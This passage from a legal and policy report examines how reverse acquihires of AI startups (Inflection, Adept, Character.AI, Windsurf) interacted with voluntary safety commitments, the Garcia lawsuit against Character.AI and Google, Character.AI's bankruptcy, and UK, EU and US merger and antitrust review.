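*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, committed each company to decide when a model's severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep them below that threshold. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the threshold. It also had to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

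The companies promised to stop, but each set its own thresholds, so a signatory with no published framework had not yet said when it would do so. The companies described the commitments as voluntary and reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. The text gave no court or government the power to enforce it, and it predated today's statutes on frontier AI developers, so Inflection was not legally bound even after it signed.

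The commitments also covered only "frontier" AI, which the text defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By the autumn of 2024 Inflection had stopped competing to build such models, and the people who might have built one for it worked at Microsoft, so it could meet the commitments without doing anything.

The CMA published no term of the deal that required Microsoft to take on Inflection's safety commitments. In its account, neither the job offers nor the agreements dealt with safety. The CMA withheld some of the terms, so such a clause may exist. It also treated Inflection after the deal as a third party, separate from the business that had moved to Microsoft.

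Inflection could have asked for such a clause. Owners can attach conditions to a licence, and some AI developers forbid particular uses of the models they release. But the clause would have covered only Microsoft's use of Inflection's technology, not the new models that Suleyman's team trained at Microsoft, unless Microsoft had separately promised to extend it to them.

### What the hiring firms had promised

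Microsoft, Amazon and Google were under no enforceable pause commitment, but all three had their own safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, at the deadline the Seoul signatories had agreed to. The Inflection and Adept teams therefore joined companies that had not yet published such thresholds, while the Character.AI group joined one that had.

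| Deal | The startup's public commitments | The hiring firm's public commitments at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | Public benefit purpose; White House commitments | White House commitments |
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments | White House and Seoul commitments |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | Neither | White House and Seoul commitments; Google DeepMind's framework |
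| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | Neither | White House and Seoul commitments; Google DeepMind's framework |

In three of the four deals, researchers left a startup that had signed neither set of commitments for a company that had signed both. These moves brought more AI research under the commitments, but any effect may have been small, since each firm wrote its own framework and could change it.

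Character.AI's founders had earlier left Google after it refused to release LaMDA. According to a complaint against them and Google, the company cited its safety and fairness policies but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They released their own chatbot about a year after founding Character.AI. Shazeer has given a milder reason for leaving. If the complaint is right, Google's safety policy blocked a release, and the researchers left and did the same work at a company without that policy, without needing a licence or waiver.

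### The case against Google

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. He had started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and grew deeply attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia argued that the company had released a defective product that did not check users' ages and whose chatbots often insisted that they were real people. She also sued Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, though she later dropped Alphabet.

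Setzer died more than five months before Google hired the founders, so Garcia had to connect Google to the chatbot before then. She alleged that Google had developed the underlying technology and, from May 2023, had supplied the cloud computing on which the chatbot ran. Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares, in exchange for the computing. It withdrew the note as part of the 2024 deal.

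In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, after the defendants asked her to dismiss it before either side gathered evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they could plausibly make the defendant liable, so Conway did not decide whether Google had done any of the things Garcia alleged.

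She accepted three theories against Google, one of which treated it as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company played a substantial role in building the part into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Google replied that Character.AI contained no proprietary Google parts. Conway agreed that Google would not be liable if the startup had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She cited a case in which a court refused to treat a brand-name drug company as a supplier after a generic drugmaker copied its label. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the chatbot's design, and that the product could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway held that these allegations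 were enough for the claim to continue. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which had led her son to read too much into its replies.

To claim that Google aided and abetted Character.AI, Garcia had to allege that Google gave it substantial help and actually knew of its wrongdoing, not just that Google should have known. She cited research in which Google's own employees had warned that people might attribute too much meaning to a language model's output. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

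On whether Google had helped Character.AI, the judge distinguished the case from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group by offering it the same services as everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

The inference about Google's knowledge is the weaker part of this reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problem after 2021, or how Character.AI had changed the technology. That evidence might have shown that Google thought the problem was fixed, and could have reversed the result later in the case.

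Garcia's third theory, unjust enrichment, was that Google had profited unfairly from her son. Florida law requires the plaintiff to have given the benefit directly to the defendant. Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had gained access to models trained on users' conversations. Conway rejected this because any benefit to Google was indirect. She let the claim continue only because Garcia also alleged that Google had access to the user data itself, including her son's. The argument Conway rejected was the closest to the 2024 deal, in which Google licensed the startup's models.

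The judge also let Garcia's other main claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

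### What the 2024 deal had to do with it

A Google spokesperson told Law360, for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed any part of the app. Google also said that it held only a licence and owned no stake in the startup, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, which companies can usually say after a reverse acquihire.

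Google remained in the case despite this defence because the theories Conway accepted depended on what Google itself had allegedly done before the deal, not on ownership. The ruling therefore doesn't show that hiring a startup's leaders makes the hiring firm liable for the startup's product. A cloud provider that had never hired anyone from Character.AI could in principle have faced much the same claims. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, similarly described the ruling as making it possible to hold Google liable for supplying the digital infrastructure behind the chatbot.

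American courts sometimes hold a company that bought another's assets, but not its shares, responsible for the seller's liabilities. They may do so when the buyer is in substance a continuation of the seller, or when the two have merged in all but name. Conway's order does not discuss this doctrine. A plaintiff who tried it against Google would have had to explain why it applied when Character.AI still had about a hundred employees, millions of users and its own technology. The argument might have been easier to make against Microsoft, which hired nearly all of Inflection's staff.

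Garcia used the 2024 deal to argue that the founders could be sued in Florida. They said the court had no power over them because they did not live there. Her lawyers replied that Character.AI was legally the founders' "alter ego", a company with no real independence from them. The lawyers cited her allegation that the founders had set up the startup to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google and left a "shell of a company" behind. Conway refused to dismiss the founders for the time being, but allowed them to ask again after ninety days, to give Garcia a chance to gather evidence. "Shell" was a strong word for a company that still ran a popular service, but it was a fairer description of its ability to develop new models.

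At the hearing in April 2025, almost nine months after the deal, the defendants told Conway that Google was the only company with a licence to Character.AI's language model. The licence was non-exclusive, so other companies could have been granted one.

Claims against the founders personally did not depend on where they worked. Employing Shazeer did not make Google liable for what he had done at Character.AI, and the same is true of OpenAI. He now works there, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

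### How the cases ended

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google before trial. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy (2026), *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The families alleged that the chatbots had harmed their children's mental health or encouraged them to hurt themselves.

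One of the filings described "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Conway dismissed Garcia's case the same day and gave the parties ninety days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The families' lawyers said the settlement covered all the claims they had filed against Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. The parties did not announce the terms.

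A settlement ends a dispute without deciding it, so no judge or jury found that Character.AI's chatbot caused a death, that Google supplied a defective component or that Google knew of a danger. Google may have paid most, some or none of the money. A company can settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of internal documents.

The settlement shows that Google remained a defendant until the end and wanted the claims against it resolved. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's May 2025 ruling, but it does not bind other judges and concerns only what a plaintiff must allege for a case to proceed.

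### A bankrupt company and its obligations

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company hoped to find a buyer that would keep the service running and said it would otherwise shut the service down, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties.

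The lawsuits were probably not the largest of Character.AI's financial problems. In a court filing, the company cited its high costs, along with potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI disputes, also repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. Character.AI spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Many employees had left because they doubted the company would survive.

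Character.AI lasted twenty-six months after Google's deal, eight months longer than its interim chief executive had said the money would last. It had kept its users and its legal risks. If Google had bought the company's shares, a Google subsidiary would have carried those risks. Instead, people with unpaid claims against Character.AI must rely mainly on what its assets sell for in bankruptcy. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain how the court will treat the lawsuits. Google is a much better defendant for claimants, provided they can show that Google itself did something wrong.

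Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the company, its product or its user data must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they reserved the right to object but had not yet opposed any sale. They could intervene because a court was supervising the sale. No court supervised Google's August 2024 deal, so the states had no similar opportunity to attach conditions.

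Inflection alone made its safety commitments, and nobody had the right to enforce them against it, let alone against Microsoft. Garcia could sue because she alleged an injury, and she could sue anyone she thought had contributed to the harm, whether or not they had promised anything. But a claim like hers arises only after someone has been hurt, whereas a pause commitment is meant to stop the work before then.

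## How did merger authorities in the UK and the EU respond?

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, examined its effect on competition and cleared it on 4 September 2024. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the case two weeks later because a court ruling about a different deal had taken away its power to review this one.

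The CMA's monitoring staff identified Microsoft's deal with Inflection as worth investigating. The CMA sent Microsoft a request for information dated 22 March 2024, three days after the deal was announced, but did not open its formal investigation until 16 July. It gained extra time partly because the parties failed to comply with formal demands for information in May and June. By the time it reached its decision, Inflection's former staff had been working at Microsoft for more than five months.

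### The UK test for a merger

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal that creates a "relevant merger situation". This requires that two enterprises have come under common ownership or control, so that they are no longer distinct, and that the deal is large enough, measured by turnover or share of supply. If the deal is complete, the CMA has four months to act, counted from the deal or from the date it became public, whichever is later.

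The Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so an enterprise need not be a whole company. Microsoft could take over some of Inflection's activities while Inflection remained a separate company with its own shareholders. The CMA considers the substance of a deal as well as its legal form, and the Act does not set a minimum size for an enterprise or list what it must contain.

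A company that merely buys equipment or hires workers has acquired what lawyers call "bare assets", not an enterprise, so UK merger control does not apply. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Société Coopérative de Production SeaFrance SA v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2015) that Parliament did not want to hold back a growing business simply because it used resources that another business had once used.

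It can be hard to tell a collection of assets from a business, as the SeaFrance case shows. SeaFrance ran ferries between Dover and Calais until November 2011. A French court put the company into liquidation in January 2012, and most of its employees lost their jobs, though some stayed on to keep the ships ready to sail. In July 2012 Groupe Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel's operator, bought nearly everything SeaFrance had owned, including three ships, the brand and the customer lists, after offering €65 million.

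Eurotunnel arranged for a cooperative set up by former SeaFrance workers to run the ships, and the ferries started again in August. Between 80% and 90% of the service's workers had come from SeaFrance. SeaFrance's parent company had encouraged this by promising employers up to €25,000 for each former employee they hired.

The Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, treated Eurotunnel's purchase as a merger that would harm competition across the Channel. A tribunal sent the case back, and the CMA reached the same conclusion. The CMA barred Eurotunnel from running the former SeaFrance passenger ships out of Dover for ten years. The Court of Appeal disagreed by two to one, holding that Eurotunnel had obtained only the means to build a similar new business, particularly because it had not acquired the crews.

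In December 2015 the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the CMA's decision. It held that the test is economic continuity. A buyer acquires an enterprise if the assets give it more than it could have obtained by buying and hiring on the open market, and if that advantage exists because the assets were used together in the earlier business. Eurotunnel had acquired ships in working order, a known brand and substantially the same staff, and the judges accepted the CMA's description of what was left of SeaFrance as "the embers of an enterprise".

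The Supreme Court also held that the Court of Appeal had given too much weight to whether the liquidation had legally ended the workers' employment. This helped the CMA in the Inflection case, where every employee who moved had ended one contract and signed another. But Eurotunnel had bought nearly all of SeaFrance's assets, whereas Microsoft took on staff, a licence and some computing capacity, and Inflection kept the chatbot, the brand and ownership of the technology.

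The CMA therefore had to rely more heavily on the staff, and it had some support for doing so. The Competition Commission had remarked in the ferry case that key staff may be an enterprise in a skilled service industry. Under the CMA's own guidance, a group of employees can also be an enterprise if their know-how allows a business activity to continue.

### Microsoft's arguments and the CMA's answers

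Microsoft argued that it had obtained bare assets. Its main point was that the employees had moved one by one and that no minimum number had to accept. It said this kind of hiring is part of a free and competitive labour market and cannot be the purchase of a business.

The CMA replied that the result mattered more than the sequence of contracts. The vast majority of the staff had moved, and only after Inflection and its shareholders had signed the waiver. Microsoft had been willing to hire any one person regardless of the others, but the CMA thought this was to be expected where companies compete hard for AI staff, and that it did not show Microsoft had hired a set of unconnected individuals.

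This answer is convincing in the Inflection deal because the startup cooperated. It would be weaker against a company that recruited a team without asking the team's employer for anything. There would then be no waiver to tie the moves together, although the CMA could still point to how many people had left and what work they took up.

Microsoft's second argument was that Inflection was still in business and controlled its "commercial destiny", because it owned its products and technology and could license them to anyone. When Inflection limited free use of Pi in August 2024, Microsoft wrote to the CMA again, citing this as further evidence that Pi's future remained with Inflection.

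Microsoft also said that Inflection was an "AI studio" whose consumer and business products could not be separated. In its account, Pi showed what the technology could do, and selling the technology to companies would fund Pi. Microsoft argued that because it had not taken over this combined business model, Inflection's business had not continued at Microsoft.

The CMA did not accept this description, which would have made Microsoft's case much stronger. It found that personal AI had been Inflection's main focus and had occupied most of its staff, while the plans to sell to companies were preliminary. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, part of a business's activities can count as an enterprise. Microsoft could therefore leave those plans behind and still have taken over an enterprise, in this case the work of developing AI products for consumers.

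The remaining dispute was over whether that work had continued. Microsoft said the new staff worked only on its own AI projects, centred on Copilot. The CMA accepted that they were working on Copilot but concluded that they were continuing Inflection's consumer plans at Microsoft, including work on emotional intelligence and fine-tuning. It relied on Microsoft's board papers, planning documents from both companies and what Suleyman had told Inflection's staff on the day of the announcement. The CMA withheld almost all of the wording of this evidence from the published decision, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the plans at Microsoft matched Inflection's.

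Microsoft had said that it needed the licence only to protect its new employees from lawsuits. This hardly affected the CMA's conclusion, because the CMA held that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without a licence, and that the licence reinforced this. In its summary, the CMA was more cautious, saying that hiring a team with relevant know-how "may" fall within its powers "even without further assets".

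No court has tested this principle in the Inflection case. Microsoft had little reason to challenge a decision that allowed the deal, and the CMA did not have to decide a case about a team alone because Microsoft also obtained a licence. The principle is still the most important part of the decision for later deals, because it means a hiring firm cannot be sure of avoiding UK merger control by leaving out the licence.

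It is less clear how large a share of the staff has to move, because the CMA set no threshold and did not need one in the Inflection case. Google took only about a quarter of Character.AI's staff, but Character.AI then planned to stop developing its own language models. On the CMA's reasoning, one could argue that the researchers who left were the part of the business that developed models. Google could reply that it already had such a team and that the new hires joined its existing work.

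### Whose chatbot counted

The CMA still had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's UK turnover was below the threshold, so the alternative was the share-of-supply test. This test requires that the merging enterprises supply the same kind of product, together account for at least 25% of its UK supply, and have increased their share through the merger.

The CMA has wide discretion in choosing what to measure, and it chose UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. Microsoft had supplied the figures for fourteen chatbots but objected to their use. It said that it had put the list together as best it could and that the data left out visits through apps. It also said that no share of supply had moved with the employees, because they did not own a chatbot and Pi had stayed with Inflection.

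The CMA answered that the team had supplied a chatbot through Pi before the deal and was doing so through Copilot afterwards. It treated Pi's visits just before the deal as the best available measure of the team's strength. This is somewhat artificial, since Pi's users did not move to Microsoft. But if the CMA could never attribute a startup's share of supply to the team hired from it, a hiring firm could always avoid the share of supply test by leaving the startup's product behind.

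| UK visits to chatbot websites, February 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Gemini | 10–20% |
| Character.AI | 5–10% |
| Copilot | No more than 5% |
| Pi | No more than 5% |

Copilot and Pi together had at most 10% of the visits, below the required 25%. The CMA reached 60–70% by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it believed that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had given Microsoft the ability to materially influence OpenAI's policy. On these figures, the CMA could review the Inflection deal only because of Microsoft's separate relationship with OpenAI.

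In the same table, Gemini and Character.AI had a combined share of between 15% and 30%. If the CMA had used this measure for Google's deal with Character.AI five months later, the total might have been above or below the test's threshold.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

Having established that it could review the deal, the CMA had to decide whether there was a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition. If so, it would refer the deal to a panel for an in-depth inquiry. It considered possible harm to competition in consumer chatbots and in foundation models, and treated both markets as worldwide.

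The reasoning behind both is that a rival may force a company to keep its prices down and its quality up, and that absorbing the rival removes that pressure. Innovation counts as well as price. The CMA did not have to prove that a rival's planned products would have succeeded, but it did have to find that the rival was putting, or might come to put, real pressure on Microsoft.

It found little sign of this in the market for consumer chatbots. Pi ranked tenth among the fourteen chatbots and was substantially smaller than the ninth. Its UK visits hardly grew between January and April 2024, while many competitors grew materially. Microsoft regularly monitored other rivals, but rarely Inflection.

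Inflection believed that it led the field in emotional intelligence. The CMA asked Inflection's competitors, most of whom did not know the company well enough to say. Many competitors said that others had similar abilities, and one named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI. One expected emotional intelligence to matter more in uses such as online therapy but to remain at best a marginal advantage for chatbots. Others disagreed and thought it would become more important.

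There is no agreed way to measure emotional intelligence in a chatbot, so the CMA could not test Inflection's belief directly. The lack of interest from Microsoft's competitors is still fairly good evidence against that belief, because they had, if anything, a reason to exaggerate what Microsoft had gained.

For foundation models, the CMA looked mainly at Inflection's planned AI studio for business customers. The studio's models and fine-tuning methods were largely the same as Pi's, so Pi's weaknesses were relevant here too. Some companies said emotional intelligence could be useful in customer service, but Inflection's model had not impressed potential customers.

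The CMA accepted that Inflection had talented engineers and leaders, but concluded that the company would probably not have become a stronger competitor because larger rivals were already developing similar features. It therefore cleared the deal without an in-depth inquiry. Because Inflection was a weak competitor, it is hard to predict from this decision what the CMA would do if a firm hired the staff of a strong one.

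The CMA examined only competition questions at this stage. Its published decision mentions safety only as one of the qualities, alongside accuracy, price and speed, by which developers and customers compare models. It does not discuss Inflection's public benefit purpose or the voluntary commitments Inflection had made at the White House and in Seoul. The CMA did not have to decide whether Microsoft would honour a promise Inflection had made, except perhaps where customers valued the promise and the deal left them with a worse product.

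Merger control exists to protect competition. The authorities can impose demanding conditions for that purpose, as the ten-year ban on Eurotunnel shows, but they have no general duty to enforce a company's promises to the public.

### The EU's attempt to review the deal

Companies must notify the European Commission of a merger or other lasting change of control over a business, which EU law calls a "concentration", if their turnover is above certain thresholds. Microsoft's deal with Inflection was below those thresholds, and the companies had not notified any member state either. The Commission could review the deal only under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask the Commission to examine a smaller deal that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory.

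The European Commission questioned both companies, concluded in July 2024 that the deal met the conditions for a referral, and wrote to the member states inviting them to make one (European Commission, 2024). Seven member states then requested a referral.

At the time, the Commission was accepting requests to review a deal even from countries that had no power to review it under their own laws. It had done this in 2021, when Illumina, a US supplier of gene-sequencing systems, was buying GRAIL, a developer of cancer tests that run on such systems. GRAIL's turnover was too low to meet the thresholds, but the Commission thought this figure understated the company's importance. France asked for a review, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request.

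Illumina completed its purchase of GRAIL in August 2021 without waiting for the Commission's decision. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022, fined Illumina about €432 million in 2023 for completing it early, and ordered it to give up GRAIL. Illumina did so in June 2024 by making GRAIL a separate, publicly traded company. Meanwhile, it was contesting the Commission's right to review the deal.

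On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled for Illumina, holding that a member state with its own merger-control law cannot refer a deal that it has no power to examine under that law. The Commission had therefore lacked jurisdiction from the start. Three days later it withdrew its decisions, including the prohibition and the fine (European Commission, *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024).

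The seven requests about Inflection had the same defect. The Commission had until 19 September to decide whether to accept them. All seven member states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

In the same announcement, the European Commission said it considered the deal a concentration. Its reasons were that Microsoft had obtained all the assets needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced on the day of the deal that it would turn to a different activity. In its view, these together amounted to a structural change in the market.

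The Commission agreed with the CMA about the form of the deal, but gave more weight to what happened to the company left behind. Its reasoning would be harder to apply to Character.AI, which kept running its chatbot for millions of people, or to Windsurf, which still had a working product and hundreds of business customers after its deal with Google.

The Commission's view has less legal weight than the CMA's finding because it appears in a press statement, not in a decision Microsoft could have challenged in court. The Commission also did not examine the effect on competition in detail. In July it had thought the deal met every condition for a referral, including a threat to competition. But the CMA, which had internal documents and evidence from competitors, found no realistic prospect of harm, so a full EU review might well have ended the same way.

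### The Dutch and German authorities

The Netherlands was one of the countries that had asked for a review. Its competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), explained why in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*. The ACM feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer, leaving consumers and businesses with fewer chatbots to choose from and making it harder for others to enter the market.

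Some of the ACM's account is doubtful. It said that Pi's success had quickly brought substantial growth in users, whereas the CMA found that Pi's UK visits had been almost flat in early 2024. The two authorities may have looked at different periods or countries. The ACM also wrote that Microsoft had obtained the intellectual property rights to the model and the chatbot, although Microsoft had only a non-exclusive licence. The ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, was more careful, saying it remained to be seen whether the deal would have any negative consequences.

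The ACM asked for a "call-in power", which would let it examine a deal below the turnover thresholds if the deal looked harmful at first glance. Startups often have low turnover but high value, so a test based on turnover misses them. After the Illumina ruling, the power would also let the ACM refer such deals to the Commission, because a country can refer a deal that it can examine itself.

Germany already had a way to review expensive purchases of companies with low sales, but only if the target did substantial business in Germany. In November 2024 its competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, concluded that Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's staff, together with the licence, was a concentration under German law. It did not review the deal further because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

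The UK, Dutch and German authorities and the European Commission all treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in substance, but only the UK's CMA had a size test that the deal could meet. Inflection's small sales therefore did more than the deal's structure to shield Microsoft from merger control.

The UK has since widened its merger test through the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since January 2025, the CMA can also review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of UK supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a connection with the UK. Under this test, the CMA does not have to show that the two companies supply the same product. This makes it easier to review a large company's deal with a startup, but the CMA must still find that an enterprise has changed hands.

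### Why the OpenAI partnership did not qualify

In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's much larger relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and held an exclusive licence to its technology, apart from certain items including artificial general intelligence. For years it had also been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that no relevant merger situation existed, whereas Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which involved about $650 million and a non-exclusive licence, had created one.

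In the Inflection case, the CMA had to decide whether the staff and technology that moved to Microsoft were an enterprise, since Microsoft plainly controlled them after the move. OpenAI was obviously an enterprise, but its staff and business had stayed where they were, so the CMA had to decide how much control Microsoft had over it.

UK law recognises three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and a controlling interest. A move from a lower level to a higher one can count as a new merger. The CMA believed that Microsoft had reached the lowest level with its first investment in OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft agreed.

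The CMA investigated too late to review Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. It had not thought the investment worth examining at the time, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. It could therefore review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. Microsoft's existing influence had, however, allowed the CMA to count the ChatGPT visits it needed to review the Inflection deal.

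The evidence on control was mixed. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its position. In 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also made a deal with Apple, found new investors and decided for itself which models to build.

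In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating, Microsoft announced that it had loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. The CMA gave this change particular weight in finding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's policy but did not determine it. The CMA might have found this harder to decide a year earlier. It also stressed that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

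The CMA had opened the investigation because of OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the company dismissed Sam Altman and most of its staff petitioned for his return and threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and it confirmed that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. After Altman's return, OpenAI largely replaced its board.

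The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But it found that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver", because OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition and Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board. If the employees had moved, the CMA could have asked whether they were an enterprise, as it later did with Inflection's staff. Because they stayed, Microsoft's offer to hire them was only one piece of evidence about its control over OpenAI, and was not enough to create a merger.

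## How did US antitrust authorities respond?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department enforce US merger law. Journalists have reported inquiries by both since 2024, and officials at both have publicly criticised reverse acquihires. Neither agency has blocked or undone one. US enforcers "have not yet taken action", according to *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown dated 26 November.

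The US agencies have published no decision comparable to the CMA's on Microsoft and Inflection. Most accounts of their inquiries come from unnamed sources, and the legal arguments come mainly from academics and law firms.

### What companies must notify

Under the HSR Act, companies must notify both agencies before a large purchase of voting shares or assets, then wait up to thirty days before closing. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more documents. The duty to notify starts at $133.9 million for 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Companies must always file above a second, higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, the duty also depends on the parties' annual sales and total assets, as Fridman explains. Purchased assets are valued at the price paid or their fair market value, whichever is greater.

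The reported payments to all the startups were far above $133.9 million. Fridman writes that ordinary acquisitions would have required a filing. The firms did not file because, on their reading, they had only hired individuals and taken a licence, without buying shares or assets.

The agencies' usual practice supports the firms' reading. Fridman says the agencies generally use accounting measures of a deal's tangible assets, such as land and machinery, and tend to overlook intangible ones, such as software designs, research in progress and a company's reputation. In 2019, companies acquired nearly eight times as much in intangible assets as in tangible ones. An approach designed for factories therefore misses most of what a buyer gets when it acquires an AI company.

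### When a licence counts as a purchase

The agencies treat some licences as purchases. In joint guidelines issued in 2017, they said they would apply merger analysis to outright sales of intellectual property and to exclusive licences. An owner who grants an exclusive licence gives up the right to license the technology to anyone else, which makes the deal close to a sale.

The four startups' licences were described as non-exclusive, but the agencies also said they would look at whether such a licence was exclusive in practice. Google's licence from Windsurf almost certainly was not, since Cognition bought the technology three days later. Google was still the only licensee of Character.AI's language model in April 2025, according to the defendants in the Garcia case, but Character.AI still owned the model and could have licensed it to others. Fridman suggests that the agencies could call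 Microsoft the real owner of Inflection's technology because Inflection changed its business after the deal. That would be difficult to show, since Inflection's new business was selling access to the same technology.

Since 2013, under a rule specific to the drug industry, the FTC has treated a transfer of pharmaceutical patent rights as an asset purchase, even if the owner keeps a limited right to manufacture for the licensee. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in 2015 and accepted that the FTC may write rules for a single industry. Fridman concludes that a transfer need not be exclusive to count as an asset purchase. But the rule is weaker support for including the AI licences than this suggests, because a drug company that may manufacture only for its licensee has given up nearly everything, whereas Inflection gave up very little. The court also deferred to the FTC's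 interpretation of the Act under a doctrine that the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

### The rule against avoidance

A deal whose terms don't trigger notification may still require it under rule 801.90 of the HSR regulations. If the parties use a device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", the agencies disregard the device and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the transaction.

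The FTC's 2019 case against the Japanese companies Canon and Toshiba shows how this works. When Canon wanted to buy a Toshiba subsidiary, Toshiba first restructured the subsidiary's ownership. It then sold all the voting shares for $900 to a company set up to hold them until Canon was ready to take control. At the same time, it sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion, so Canon had paid the full price but on paper did not control the subsidiary. The two companies settled the case for $5 million, less than 0.1% of the price.

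Once the FTC disregarded the intermediary, it was left with an ordinary purchase of a company. In a reverse acquihire, the agencies would still have to show that the team and the licence were assets under the HSR Act. They would also have to prove the deal's purpose. The CMA did not publish two of the motives it found in Microsoft's internal documents, but US investigators can demand such documents themselves.

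A company that fails to file when required can owe up to $53,088 a day, according to *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*, a WilmerHale article on Mondaq. A thousand days, slightly more than the time between the Inflection deal and Mayer Brown's review, would cost about $53 million. That is roughly 8% of what Microsoft paid Inflection and an even smaller share of what Google paid in the Character.AI deal. A firm in a hurry might be willing to pay that. The agencies still enforce the duty to file, and collected a $12 million penalty from Edwards and Genesis, according to The Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026).

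### Challenging a deal that nobody notified

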